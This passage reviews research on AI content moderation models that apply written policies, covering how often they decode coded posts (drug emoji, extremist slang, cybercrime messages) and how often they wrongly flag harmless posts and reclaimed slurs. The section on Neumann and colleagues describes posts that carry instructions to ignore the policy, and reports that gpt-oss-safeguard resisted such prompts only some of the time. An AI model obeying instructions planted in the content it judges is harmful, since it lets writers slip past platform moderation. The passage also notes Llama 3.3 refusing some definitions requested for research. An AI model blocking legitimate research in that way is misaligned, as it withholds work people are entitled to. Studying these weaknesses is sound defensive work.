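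The advantage was less consistent on public data. On a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9 per cent, against 79.8 for GPT-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a set of user queries to a chatbot, GPT-5-thinking scored 81.0 per cent and the two smaller models scored 79.3 and 79.9.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every post also takes a lot of computation, so in areas such as self-harm OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. These classifiers are designed for high recall, but if they miss a coded post, it never reaches Safety Reasoner, which might have decoded it.

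### CoPE and contradictory examples

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model that answers with a single 0 or 1 and gives no reasons. Researchers at Zentropi and Stanford built it by fine-tuning the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They wanted it to follow any policy it was given, even one that conflicted with common ideas about harmful speech.

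In contradictory example training, each training item consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears with different labels under different policies. For example, a mild insult might violate a hate-speech policy that forbids subtle slights against many groups, but not one that forbids only violent threats against a few. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would give the same answer under both policies and get one wrong. To get both right, it has to use the policy text.

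The researchers started with a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. They wrote four stricter or more permissive versions of each. In some areas they then made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group from a list. This gave them about 15 to 25 policies in each of those areas.

The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. If a rule merely forbids "offensive" posts, a model can get good results by guessing what most people find offensive. To find unclear wording, the researchers used a procedure they call binocular labelling:

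1. They wrote a policy and asked Claude 3 Opus to change as much of the language as possible without changing the meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labelled the same posts under both versions.
3. People reviewed the posts that had received different labels and chose the label that followed the policy more faithfully.
4. The researchers revised the policy to remove the ambiguity and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

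This saves a great deal of manual work, because people review only the disagreements. Binocular labelling can find unclear policies, but it misses codes that the labelling tool doesn't recognise. If SafetyKit interprets a snowflake as a reference to weather, for example, it will clear the post under both versions of a drug policy. Because the labels agree, no one reviews the post, and the mistake enters the training data as a correct answer.

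Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy versions that they had kept out of training. The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o. ETHOS is a hate-speech dataset made by other researchers.

| Test | CoPE precision / recall / F1 | GPT-4o precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89 / 93 / 91% | 97 / 78 / 87% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 80 / 88 / 84% | 91 / 78 / 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93 / 87 / 90% | 64 / 89 / 75% |
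| Sexual content | 96 / 83 / 89% | 95 / 72 / 82% |
| Self-harm | 83 / 93 / 88% | 84 / 93 / 88% |
| Harassment | 69 / 78 / 73% | 100 / 17 / 30% |

These are strong results for a model that can run on a single consumer graphics card. But except on ETHOS, where the two models tied, the tests used policies and labels that the researchers had made themselves, which probably favoured CoPE. The paper lists drug sales and violent threats among its test areas but gives no separate results for them.

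### Fidelity to the plain meaning

One stated aim of CoPE is "fidelity", which Chakrabarti and colleagues describe as a faithful interpretation of a policy's plain meaning. They argue from how large platforms already work. Senior policy staff can consider what the platform is trying to achieve, but have time for only a tiny fraction of posts. Frontline reviewers make many of the remaining decisions, and they mostly have to apply exact rules without discretion. A model that does a frontline reviewer's job should therefore follow the rules in the same way. Otherwise, the platform can't predict the effect of a policy change.

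Meta's "spirit of the policy" allowance supports this description, because ordinary reviewers cannot grant it. The comparison is incomplete, however, because frontline reviewers often have rules for when to refer a difficult post to someone else, whereas CoPE can only output 0 or 1. A platform could send posts to a person when the model's probability is near the middle, but that would miss coded posts that the model confidently misreads.

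CoPE is the more literal of the two designs because it prioritizes fidelity to the policy. The researchers used contradictory training to prevent the model from relying on a policy's gist, which is needed to interpret the policy by its purpose. They also left out policies that required the model to infer an author's intentions. That made the labels more consistent, but whether a snowflake refers to cocaine depends on what the author meant.

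A model can read a policy faithfully and still make some inferences about the post. CoPE retains whatever its base model learned about slang, and it was not trained to take a post's words at face value. If a policy defines naming a drug to include using emoji and street names, a faithful model should apply that rule. If the policy only uses the word "name", the word's plain meaning doesn't settle whether an emoji qualifies.

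### What changed in CoPE-B

CoPE-B keeps contradictory training but uses a newer base model, Gemma 4, which has 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for each token. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for the first CoPE, so even Meta's full policy would fit. The model may not apply all of a policy that fits in the prompt, though, and CoPE-B still isn't meant to apply several labels at once.

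Zentropi tested both versions on a relabelled set of posts, using policies new to both. Average F1 rose only from 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. F1 on drug content rose from 0.68 to 0.76, still below Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.87. F1 on sexual content fell from 0.95 to 0.81, which Zentropi says a better-matched policy can correct. The company describes closer adherence to custom policies as the main improvement but has left the dedicated test of this for a separate publication.

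### Separating what a post means from which rule applies

Among the newer designs, *LPG* (2026) comes closest to separating decoding a post from deciding whether the policy covers it. The model learns to reason in three stages. It works out the user's intent before it considers the policy, then selects the relevant rules and assesses whether the content violates them. Finally, it gives a verdict and, if the content is unsafe, the numbers of the violated rules.

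This allows for inference in the first stage, where the model could conclude that the snowflake post offers cocaine. The last stage is more literal, because the model must cite a rule to label a post unsafe. If the model misses a violation, a written record of the stages would help the platform find out why. If the record of the first stage mentions skiing, the model failed to decode the post. If it mentions cocaine but the verdict is still "safe", the likely cause is the rule or the model's reading of it.

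*Jev-Guard* (October 2026) handles long policies by arranging them in a tree that operators can edit, finding the applicable policy and judging the content against that policy alone. This takes 240 milliseconds on average. It chose the correct route through the tree in 93.1 per cent of test cases. In the others, the model may have judged the content against the wrong rules, which could make it miss a violation even if it understood the content.

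### Is it enough to put the rules in a prompt?

Palla and colleagues showed that small changes in how a policy is presented can change a model's verdicts. They gave GPT-4o-mini different versions of the same policies and asked it to classify playlist requests from a music platform. The model was most accurate with versions that used headings and bullet points, and least accurate with wordy versions. Its accuracy was almost identical with a version that had altered punctuation and a more concise version, at 78.9 and 79.0 per cent, but it made different mistakes with each. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would not notice that a change in punctuation had affected which users it penalised.

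This also makes errors hard to trace. A wrong verdict may come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both, and different teams may be responsible for each. Palla and colleagues also worry that platforms will start to prefer rules that models can process easily, even when a more flexible rule would serve users better.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt can't guarantee a model's behaviour. The model's developer may have given other instructions priority over the moderation policy. A post can also contain instructions, such as a command to ignore the policy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to give the system message, which holds the policy, priority over the user message, which holds the post. Yet in a chat test where user messages were designed to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the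 larger version avoided saying it 73 per cent of the time and the smaller version 51 per cent. The test didn't involve moderation, but it suggests that a writer could evade the model by putting instructions in a post, without using coded language.

Neumann and colleagues also worry about communities that moderate themselves. Volunteers learn what their rules mean by applying them and arguing about difficult cases. If a model does that work, they may lose the expertise they need to revise the rules and begin to write rules for the model instead of for each other. Volunteers may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, which would leave members unsure of the rules they must follow.

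Chakrabarti and colleagues agree that prompting an ordinary model isn't enough, and cite Palla and colleagues' finding as one of the problems. They instead trained a model, CoPE, specifically to read policies, using rules that gave consistent labels when reworded. This is a plausible remedy, but they report no test of how often CoPE changes its verdict when a policy is reworded. Zentropi advises customers to revise their policies for CoPE-B because the best phrasing may have changed. Wording evidently still matters, and the advice supports the concern that people will write rules to suit the model.

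Majumdar and colleagues found some evidence of stability, as 95 to 96 per cent of each model's predictions stayed the same when they changed the amount of policy text. But only 2.7 per cent of the random posts broke Bluesky's rules. If these rates hold for ordinary traffic, the 4 or 5 per cent of predictions that change could outnumber the real violations.

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that cheap models that can follow any policy could help small communities. A forum could write its own standards instead of accepting those of a large company, test a new rule before adopting it, and show its members the text that the model applies. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle what the rules should allow. Neumann and colleagues object that even an accurate model can't take responsibility for a decision or answer an appeal, and conclude that it should only assist people. Zentropi itself discourages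 using CoPE-B for high-stakes decisions without human review.

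## Do policy-reading models catch coded violations?

A platform that puts its rules in a prompt needs to know how often the model catches coded posts that break them. Research mixes three questions: whether a model can detect that a post is coded, whether it can explain what the code means, and whether it then finds a violation of a given policy. With the snowflake post, a model could flag the emoji as an odd fit with "message for menu" without identifying what it stands for. It could also decode the emoji and still clear the post, which would be a coverage failure.

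These abilities don't always depend on one another. In Fillies and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o-mini often classified a statement correctly without recovering the altered words. A good score for recognising or explaining code is therefore an unreliable guide to how accurately a model classifies posts, and the classification decides whether a post stays up.

### Telling that a post is coded

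Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether three models could recognise coded language in the 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts that they had annotated. They wrote six versions of a prompt, all with the same four worked examples. One version had no taxonomy of the forms that coded language can take, four had taxonomies from earlier studies, and one had the researchers' own taxonomy of 11 classes. Coded language appeared in 44.8 per cent of the posts, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

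In the table, accuracy refers to whole posts, while recall and precision refer to the individual coded expressions that the models had to mark.

| Model | Accuracy, no taxonomy | Accuracy, earlier taxonomies | Accuracy, full taxonomy | Recall, none to full | Precision, none to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 76.6–80.5% | 84.3% | 48 to 62% | 79 to 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 78.8–82.3% | 83.2% | 62 to 66% | 75 to 72% |
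| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 77.7–80.7% | 82.8% | 53 to 59% | 68 to 71% |

All three models were most accurate with the full taxonomy, but GPT-5.4 benefited far more than Sonnet. Adding the taxonomy corrected 173 of GPT-5.4's misclassifications and introduced 57 new ones. Sonnet gained one percentage point, or about 20 posts. The researchers report significance tests only for GPT-5.4, so Sonnet's gain could be due to chance.

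GPT-5.4 found 55 per cent of the coded Bluesky posts without a taxonomy and 79 per cent with the full one. On TikTok, the share rose from 63 to 76 per cent. About two thirds of the model's net improvement came from Bluesky, which supplied less than a third of the posts. With the full taxonomy, the three models still missed between 20 and 27 per cent of all coded posts.

The share of uncoded posts wrongly marked as coded also rose, from 7 to 10 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 9 to 14 per cent for Sonnet. DeepSeek V4's share stayed at 10 per cent, and its precision on individual expressions went up. Such errors matter more when coded posts are rarer than they were in this sample. If one post in 20 were coded, GPT-5.4 with the full taxonomy would correctly mark about 39 of every 1,000 posts as coded and wrongly mark about 95. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using the taxonomy to screen posts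 for further review, but not to remove them automatically.

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 were less accurate with two of the four earlier taxonomies than with no taxonomy, and Sonnet was less accurate with three of them. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to forms of code that the earlier taxonomies leave out.

The wording of the prompt probably contributed to the drop in accuracy. Every version with a taxonomy limited the task to expressions that fitted the listed categories. If the list had no category for ciphers, a model that followed the instruction would leave a cipher unmarked even if it had recognised it. Part of the drop may therefore come from models keeping to the list rather than failing to recognise code. A policy that lists known drug emoji could have the same effect if a model takes the list to be complete.

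The results also differed by type of code. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 80 per cent of the posts that contained altered spellings, such as "w33d", but only 59 per cent of those that contained ciphers and similar encodings. With the full taxonomy, it found 94 and 95 per cent respectively. For circumlocutions and euphemisms, the most likely source of coverage failures, the share it found rose from 65 to 76 per cent. These breakdowns somewhat favour the full taxonomy, because they use its classes as the categories.

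Recognizing that a post contains coded language is also easier than finding every coded expression in it. GPT-5.4 identified 95 per cent of the posts with ciphers or similar encodings but marked only 45 per cent of the encoded expressions. In a post with several coded expressions, the model needs to find only one to classify the post correctly. It marked 101 of the 257 expressions that combined two or more forms of code without a taxonomy, and 147 with the full taxonomy.

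Firoozfar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews that other researchers had collected and labelled, about half of them coded. They didn't adapt the taxonomies to Chinese. The full taxonomy again gave the highest accuracy, raising GPT-5.4 from 58 to 70 per cent, Sonnet from 72 to 81 per cent and DeepSeek V4 from 55 to 63 per cent. This time, even the incomplete taxonomies were better than none for every model.

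Without a taxonomy, the models found a much smaller share of the coded reviews in Chinese. GPT-5.4 found 17 per cent and DeepSeek V4 found 12 per cent. With the full taxonomy, they found only 42 and 26 per cent, while Sonnet found 79 per cent.

The prompts, as well as the language, may be part of the reason. They told the models to count an expression only if its meaning was sensitive, restricted or likely to attract moderation. The Chinese dataset includes coded complaints about restaurants, such as "newspaper eat" for "not tasty". The prompt did include content that harms a reputation, but a model could reasonably classify a remark about bland food as outside that category. Some of the apparent failures to recognise code may therefore reflect how the models interpreted the instructions.

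Firoozfar and colleagues prompted models to mark each coded expression and explain its meaning. They didn't score the explanations, so a model got full credit for marking "snow" even if it explained the word wrongly.

### Saying what the code means

Fillies and Paschke's 2024 test of GPT-4 on algospeak terms suggested that a little context helps the model considerably. Later studies have tested this with vocabulary that is harder for outsiders to understand.

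In *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues examined the language of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model Meta released in 2024, to define 300 terms from each forum. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups' online rhetoric rated each definition as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

The researchers varied how much information they gave the model. The shortest prompt explained what in-group language is and gave the term. A longer one added the instructions they had written for human annotators, which named the forum and described its ideology. Another version added one post that used the term, and another added ten.

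For Incels, the share of correct definitions rose from 44.7 per cent with the shortest prompt to 90.3 per cent with the instructions and ten posts. A single post helped only slightly. For Stormfront, one post helped a lot, but nine more added little, bringing the share to 73.5 per cent. De Kock and colleagues suspect that Stormfront's vocabulary depends more on acronyms and symbols. For example, "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", which no number of ordinary posts would reveal.

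Example posts could also mislead the model. "Apache" is a transphobic meme among these users, but all ten of the posts supplied for it were about helicopters. Ordinary meanings also misled the model in prompts with less context. For example, "fob" is a derogatory word for an immigrant but can also mean a key fob. In a few cases the model refused to define a term because it was hateful, mainly when the prompt didn't explain that the work was for research. A moderation system would need to handle such refusals so that the worst posts still get judged.

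Recognising code and explaining it need separate tests, because context that helps a model explain a coded term may also lead it to see code in ordinary words. In the same study, de Kock and colleagues also tested whether seven models could tell in-group terms from other words common on each forum. The best F1 scores were 80.0 per cent for Incels and 64.4 per cent for Stormfront. Fuller instructions raised these scores by about ten percentage points, but example posts did not consistently improve them. For most models, the posts raised recall and lowered precision, perhaps because knowing that a word came from an extremist forum made it look like in-group language.

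Some terms were easy for the model to spot but hard for it to define. Incels users build hundreds of words from a few parts, such as "-cel", "-maxx" and "chad". The best score for spotting Incels terms fell from 80 to 71 per cent when terms built from common parts were excluded. Those parts helped the model much less with definitions, and it sometimes thought "-cel" referred to excelling at something.

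A model moderating a general platform would probably score lower than 90.3 per cent. The test prompt said that the language was in-group and where it came from, and posts on TikTok come without that information. Newer models may need less help, since the ones tested are two years old. A moderating model also may not need a full definition. If it failed to expand "KLASP" but understood that the writer was looking for a Ku Klux Klan group, its verdict might not change. But Llama 3.3 took "roping", a term for suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships, and a mistake like that would change a verdict.

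*Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026), a study of cybercrime slang, tested whole messages instead of single terms. It started with about 1.28 million messages from 55 Discord servers, and one researcher picked 100 that looked especially hard to understand. Three graduate students wrote down what each message meant, first on its own, then with the 20 messages before and after it, and finally with the channel's full history, web searches and help from a language model. They then agreed on one interpretation of each message, and a security expert reviewed it. These interpretations were the reference for judging everyone's answers.

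Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, received the message either alone or with its 40 neighbours. Three other students compared each answer with the reference. The table gives the results out of 100 messages, with averages for the three people.

| Who interpreted the message | What they received | Match | Partial match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Message only | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
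| People | 40 neighbouring messages | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| People | Full history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Message only | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40 neighbouring messages | 58 | 23 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Message only | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 neighbouring messages | 41 | 32 | 27 |

Neighbouring messages helped the larger model much more than the smaller one. The smaller model's gain of eight messages is uncertain because the sample was small and the models' answers were partly random. The judges agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement.

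The models did far better than the students when both had the same limited context. But the students were a weak comparison, since they worked in Japanese and didn't belong to the communities they were reading. The study doesn't show how the models compare with an experienced moderator or a member of the server. The students' final score of 62.7 isn't a fair measure of human ability either, because the reference was based on their own interpretations. They had used a language model for those interpretations, which may also have brought the reference closer to a model's answers.

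The models were most likely to miss a coded phrase when it also made sense literally, a risk similar to the one with the snowflake. One model read a coded reference to child sexual abuse material as a remark about a video of pizza. It also interpreted "djs" as related to discounts, when the writer meant David Jones, an Australian department store. With enough context, the models sometimes handled altered spellings such as "m3th0d" without difficulty, which fits Fillies and colleagues' results for misspellings.

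Okatsu and colleagues argue that a longer extract from a Discord channel can add noise unless the model can work out which messages belong together. Several conversations often run through a channel at once, so the messages around a given one may belong to a different discussion. The explanation of a term may also be thousands of messages earlier. Even with the full history and web access, the students couldn't establish what "rw" meant in one message.

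### Finding a violation of a given policy

The most direct test would give a policy-reading model one policy and two versions of each violation, one plain and one coded. If the model caught 90 per cent of the plain drug offers and 60 per cent of the coded ones, the 30-point gap would show how much the code helped sellers avoid detection. No published test of this kind is known for gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE or a similar model.

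Some experiments come close to testing whether models that apply a written policy catch coded violations as often as plain ones. Fillies and colleagues compared plain and altered versions of the same false statements, but didn't use a written rule. In Cai and colleagues' simulation, the supervisor applied written rules, but the results don't show how often it caught plain and coded versions of the same offer. Chakrabarti and colleagues published CoPE's results by topic, so readers can't tell whether it missed more coded posts than plain ones. OpenAI's evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard don't separate coded from plain content either.

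The cybercrime study is still relevant to gpt-oss-safeguard because OpenAI made its two versions by further training the models that Okatsu and colleagues tested. That training included no additional cybersecurity data, so it probably didn't greatly improve the models' knowledge of cybercrime slang. It did change how they apply policies, as their higher scores on OpenAI's multi-policy test show. Gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts on coded messages therefore can't be inferred from the older models' interpretations.

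A simple formula shows what is missing. Among coded violations,

recall = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the share that the model decodes, a is the share of decoded violations that it flags, and b is the share that it flags without having decoded them. Suppose p is 58 per cent, as it was for gpt-oss-120b with context if only full matches count. If a is 90 per cent and b is 10 per cent, recall is about 56 per cent. If the policy's wording leads the model to clear most of the violations that it decodes, a might be 40 per cent. Recall then falls to about 27 per cent, although the model understands exactly as many posts as before.

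None of these decoding studies measured a or b for a written policy. Judging by Fillies and colleagues' results, b is probably higher for a false health claim with one code word than for the snowflake advertisement. Partial understanding also complicates the division. The answers gpt-oss-120b gave for 23 of the 100 Discord messages only partly matched the reference, and it might have understood some of those messages well enough to apply a rule correctly.

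In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models four sets of rules for different settings. For example, the rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for an esports chat forbid only insults based on gender, so an insult unrelated to gender would break the first but not the second. The models often failed to change their verdicts when the rules changed, especially when the rules allowed something that general safety norms discourage. *PolicyShiftGuard* found the same weakness in image moderation models.

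A model that relies on general norms might remove the snowflake post even though the rule's wording doesn't cover it. In a test that labelled posts by the policy's aim, its recall would look good and nobody would notice the gap in the wording. The model would also remove posts that the platform had chosen to allow.

Another task in the same benchmark required the model to find every violation in posts that could break several rules at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when all labels were pooled, but only 0.54 when each category had equal weight, because it did well on common violations such as insults and poorly on rarer ones such as drug abuse. It might therefore flag the insults in an openly abusive post but miss a coded drug offer, which would matter if the platform treated drug dealing more severely than insults.

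Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, labelled the posts in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed. Mistakes that the labelling models shared were therefore counted as correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was also among the best performers in the task with several violations, and its part in the labelling may have raised its score. The benchmark kept some slang and non-standard English, but the researchers didn't design it to test coded language, so it doesn't show how often models catch coded violations.

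A model can know a word's meaning and history but still misapply the policy, and applying the policy may be the hardest part of the decision. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, points out that a group's own use of such a word doesn't demean anyone, so it shouldn't count as hate under a policy that defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising speech.

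De Kock and colleagues did test verdicts of a kind, though with fixed labels and no policy text. They continued training a smaller language model on about nine million posts from each forum, then used a separate set of radical content to train it to rate how urgently a message called for intervention. Training on Incels posts raised its F1 from 64.6 to 68.1 per cent, even though most of the messages came from jihadist and alt-right sources rather than incels. This suggests that exposure to extremists' writing can improve verdicts as well as definitions, but the gain was much smaller than the improvement in Llama 3.3's definitions from ten example posts.

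The closest evidence on evasion comes from *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which found that leading language models missed most harmful Chinese posts after repeated rewriting. The overall miss rate doesn't separate decoding failures from coverage failures.

### Codes that models may have learned in training

Researchers often build test sets from code words that earlier studies or news reports have explained. If a language model was trained on those explanations, the test partly measures memory. This problem, known as contamination, affects the three studies differently.

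Firoozfar and colleagues collected recent posts between October 2025 and May 2026, but they found many of them by searching for terms from previous studies. Three of the four worked examples in their prompts also explained well-known codes: "snow" for cocaine, "corn" for porn and "kermit sewer slide" for "commit suicide". The comparison between taxonomies is still fair because every prompt had the same examples, but the overall accuracy figures may be higher than the models would achieve on unfamiliar codes.

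That study's comparison of language models with two conventional classifiers probably exaggerates the language models' advantage. The classifiers reached about 68 per cent accuracy, well below every language model, but they were tested on code words that were new to them. The researchers had split the data so that posts found with the same search term never appeared in both the training set and the test set. They couldn't do this for language models such as GPT-5.4, which may already have been trained on many of the terms.

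De Kock and colleagues' shortest prompt partly tested the model's memory, since it gave the model little besides the term itself. Both forums are public, so their posts could have been in the training data, but AI developers commonly filter out toxic text. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this filtering leaves models less able to understand extremist language. Llama 3.3 did much better when given ten posts, which shows that it could work out many meanings it couldn't recall by seeing how the terms were used.

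The Discord messages are less likely to have been in the training data, because people needed an invitation link to join the servers. The slang in them could still have appeared elsewhere. Okatsu and colleagues found that 73 of the 100 messages contained at least one term whose relevant meaning was missing from Wiktionary, the free online dictionary. If a model did much better on the other 27, that would suggest it relied on published definitions.

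Fillies and colleagues avoided the problem by using invented code words, and GPT-4o-mini identified the original words less than half the time. The success rate for a newly popular code probably lies between that result and the high scores for established terms.

If a model already knows that "420" means cannabis, the platform benefits however the model learned it. It is harder to predict how the model will handle the term that replaces "420". Example posts can help the model recognize a new code, but a platform can supply ten of them only after people have used the code at least ten times and someone has noticed. The model therefore has the fewest examples when it reads the first posts that use the code, and it may read them literally.

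## What happens to harmless posts that use the same words?

A moderator that is more suspicious of unusual wording catches more dealers but also penalises people who use the same words for purposes the policy allows.

Harmful and harmless TikTok videos about self-harm can closely resemble each other. Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, analysed 188 popular videos with hashtags such as "#sh" and "#sewerslideawerness", a sound-alike for "suicide awareness". Some videos glamorised self-harm, for example by using a cutting board as a symbol for it, with a caption about "an object I can relate to". Others discouraged viewers from hurting themselves or mourned someone who had died, and one of these listed "accidental unalive" among the dangers. A moderator that treated "unalive" as a sign of a violation would remove this warning and might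 leave up the cutting board.

Language models can also wrongly flag supportive comments written in plain words. *Moderating Harm* (2025), a test of three models on YouTube comments, found that GPT's false positives were often comments with emotional or mental-health language, including some about support for recovery. If platforms censor ordinary mental-health terms, algospeak can become the normal substitute, according to *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*. As more harmless users adopt a coded term, its use becomes weaker evidence of a violation.

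People who discuss drugs for health or news purposes have had similar problems. Gomes and Sultan (2024), in *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, describe Sesh Safety, a Facebook group where 50,000 people shared advice on reducing the risks of drug use. The group's own moderators deleted attempts to buy or sell drugs, but Facebook removed the whole group in 2018. Facebook and TikTok also repeatedly deleted posts by the news outlet DoubleBlind. When the drugs charity Release added the word "drugs" to its Instagram account title, Instagram stopped recommending the account and flagged three older posts. Gomes and Sultan collected examples and didn't measure how often such mistakes happen. The cases mostly involve plain drug vocabulary, so a moderator that also looked for coded references would have more harmless posts to misjudge.

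Emoji have even more innocent uses. The DEA lists a maple leaf as a universal sign for drugs, according to *DEA releases emoji decoder*, a report in the Crowley Post-Signal, a local newspaper. The agency advises parents to start a conversation if the emoji coincide with a change in behaviour, appearance or income. A parent can notice those changes, but a moderator sees only the post and whatever else the platform supplies.

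### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong removals

Suppose 10,000 posts contain a snowflake emoji and 200 of them are drug offers. A moderator that flagged every snowflake would catch all 200 offers, but only 2 per cent of the posts it flagged would be violations. A much better moderator might catch 80 per cent of the offers (its recall) and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless posts (its false-alarm rate). It would then flag 160 offers and 196 of the 9,800 harmless posts. Its precision would be about 45 per cent, which means that more than half of the 356 posts it flagged would be harmless.

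The table compares these two moderators with a more suspicious one and a more careful one.

| Moderator | Offers flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every snowflake | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| 80% recall, 2% false alarms | 160 | 196 | 45% |
| 95% recall, 5% false alarms | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 80% recall, 0.2% false alarms | 160 | About 20 | 89% |

The more suspicious moderator catches 30 more offers than the one in the second row but also flags 294 more harmless posts, almost ten for each extra offer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each offer does and what happens to flagged posts. Sending 490 posts to a human reviewer takes some time, whereas deleting them automatically penalises the people who wrote them.

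Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of posts that are violations before the moderator examines them. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the base rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If half of the posts were drug offers, the same 80 per cent recall and 2 per cent false alarm rate would give a precision of about 98 per cent. Researchers often build test sets with roughly equal numbers of violations and harmless posts, so a moderator can be very precise in a test and still be wrong about most of the posts it removes on a platform.

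The mistakes also add up for people who use a symbol often. If each harmless post had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, a ski resort that posted 50 snowflakes in a season would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a moderator that misreads one post from a recovery group will probably misread the next. A few communities can therefore be penalised repeatedly even when the average error rate is low.

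### Reclaimed slurs and a written exception

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group have adopted to express pride or affection. It is a form of coded language, but its users generally aren't trying to evade moderation. Meta's policy bans content that targets people with slurs but allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear.

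Meta has repeatedly failed to apply this exception. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that the company removed, then restored after the board asked about them. In one, a drag queen in Greece used a slur for gay men to describe her own walk and clothes. Another, from India, told the story of a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste term that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Only one of the five posts was in English. The board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* covers Meta's removal of one image in a Brazilian series about older lesbian couples. That image contained no slur, although two others in the series did.

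These decisions show that a written exception doesn't guarantee correct enforcement. They can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes the mistake, because the board selects cases from users' appeals. The board also doesn't say whether software or human reviewers removed the posts.

### An audit of eight models

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang tested whether models can distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word. Just under half came directly from Twitter and the rest from existing datasets. The corpus shares the name IYKYK with de Kock and colleagues' study of extremist forums, but the two are unrelated.

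At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post. They had to assume that the post's author belonged to the community, then choose one of two kinds of reclaimed use, or neither. Chance and Chang merged the two reclaimed categories, treated "neither" as derogatory and took the majority answer as the reference label. About 59 per cent of the posts counted as reclaimed.

The audit paired four moderation systems with general-purpose models. It also included Perspective API, an older toxicity-scoring tool that is being retired. The systems return different kinds of output, so Chance and Chang had to decide what counted as a "derogatory" verdict from each.

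| Moderation system | General-purpose model | Moderation output counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o | The answer "derogatory" |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | An "unsafe" verdict |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 9B | A violation probability above 0.5 |
| The Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard | WildChat's 7B model | A "harmful request" verdict |

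The systems' agreement with the community labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. A system that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only when their prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

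WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its accuracy was 37 per cent. It is designed mainly to judge requests to chatbots, and social media posts are usually not requests. The result is a reason not to use it on posts, but it doesn't show that WildGuard fails at its intended task.

Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, usually as hate. Moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than its counterpart, and the other two pairs performed similarly.

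### The annotators also disagreed

The models' low kappa scores are harder to interpret because the community members agreed little with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who built the corpus, measured agreement among annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a use was reclaimed, the score was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If people agree no more often than chance, even a model that understood the community very well would struggle to match their majority vote. Models and annotators both had their highest agreement on the b-word and their lowest on the n-word, so noisy labels may explain part of the models' poor results on the n-word.

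Other evidence that moderation disadvantages Black users doesn't depend on the reclaimed labels. Chance and colleagues found that Perspective API gave every n-word post a score of at least 0.40 for attacking someone's identity. They also compared its scores with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported as hate speech. The scores were much closer to that share when annotators imagined that the author was not Black (an average gap of 0.14) than when they imagined a Black author (0.42).

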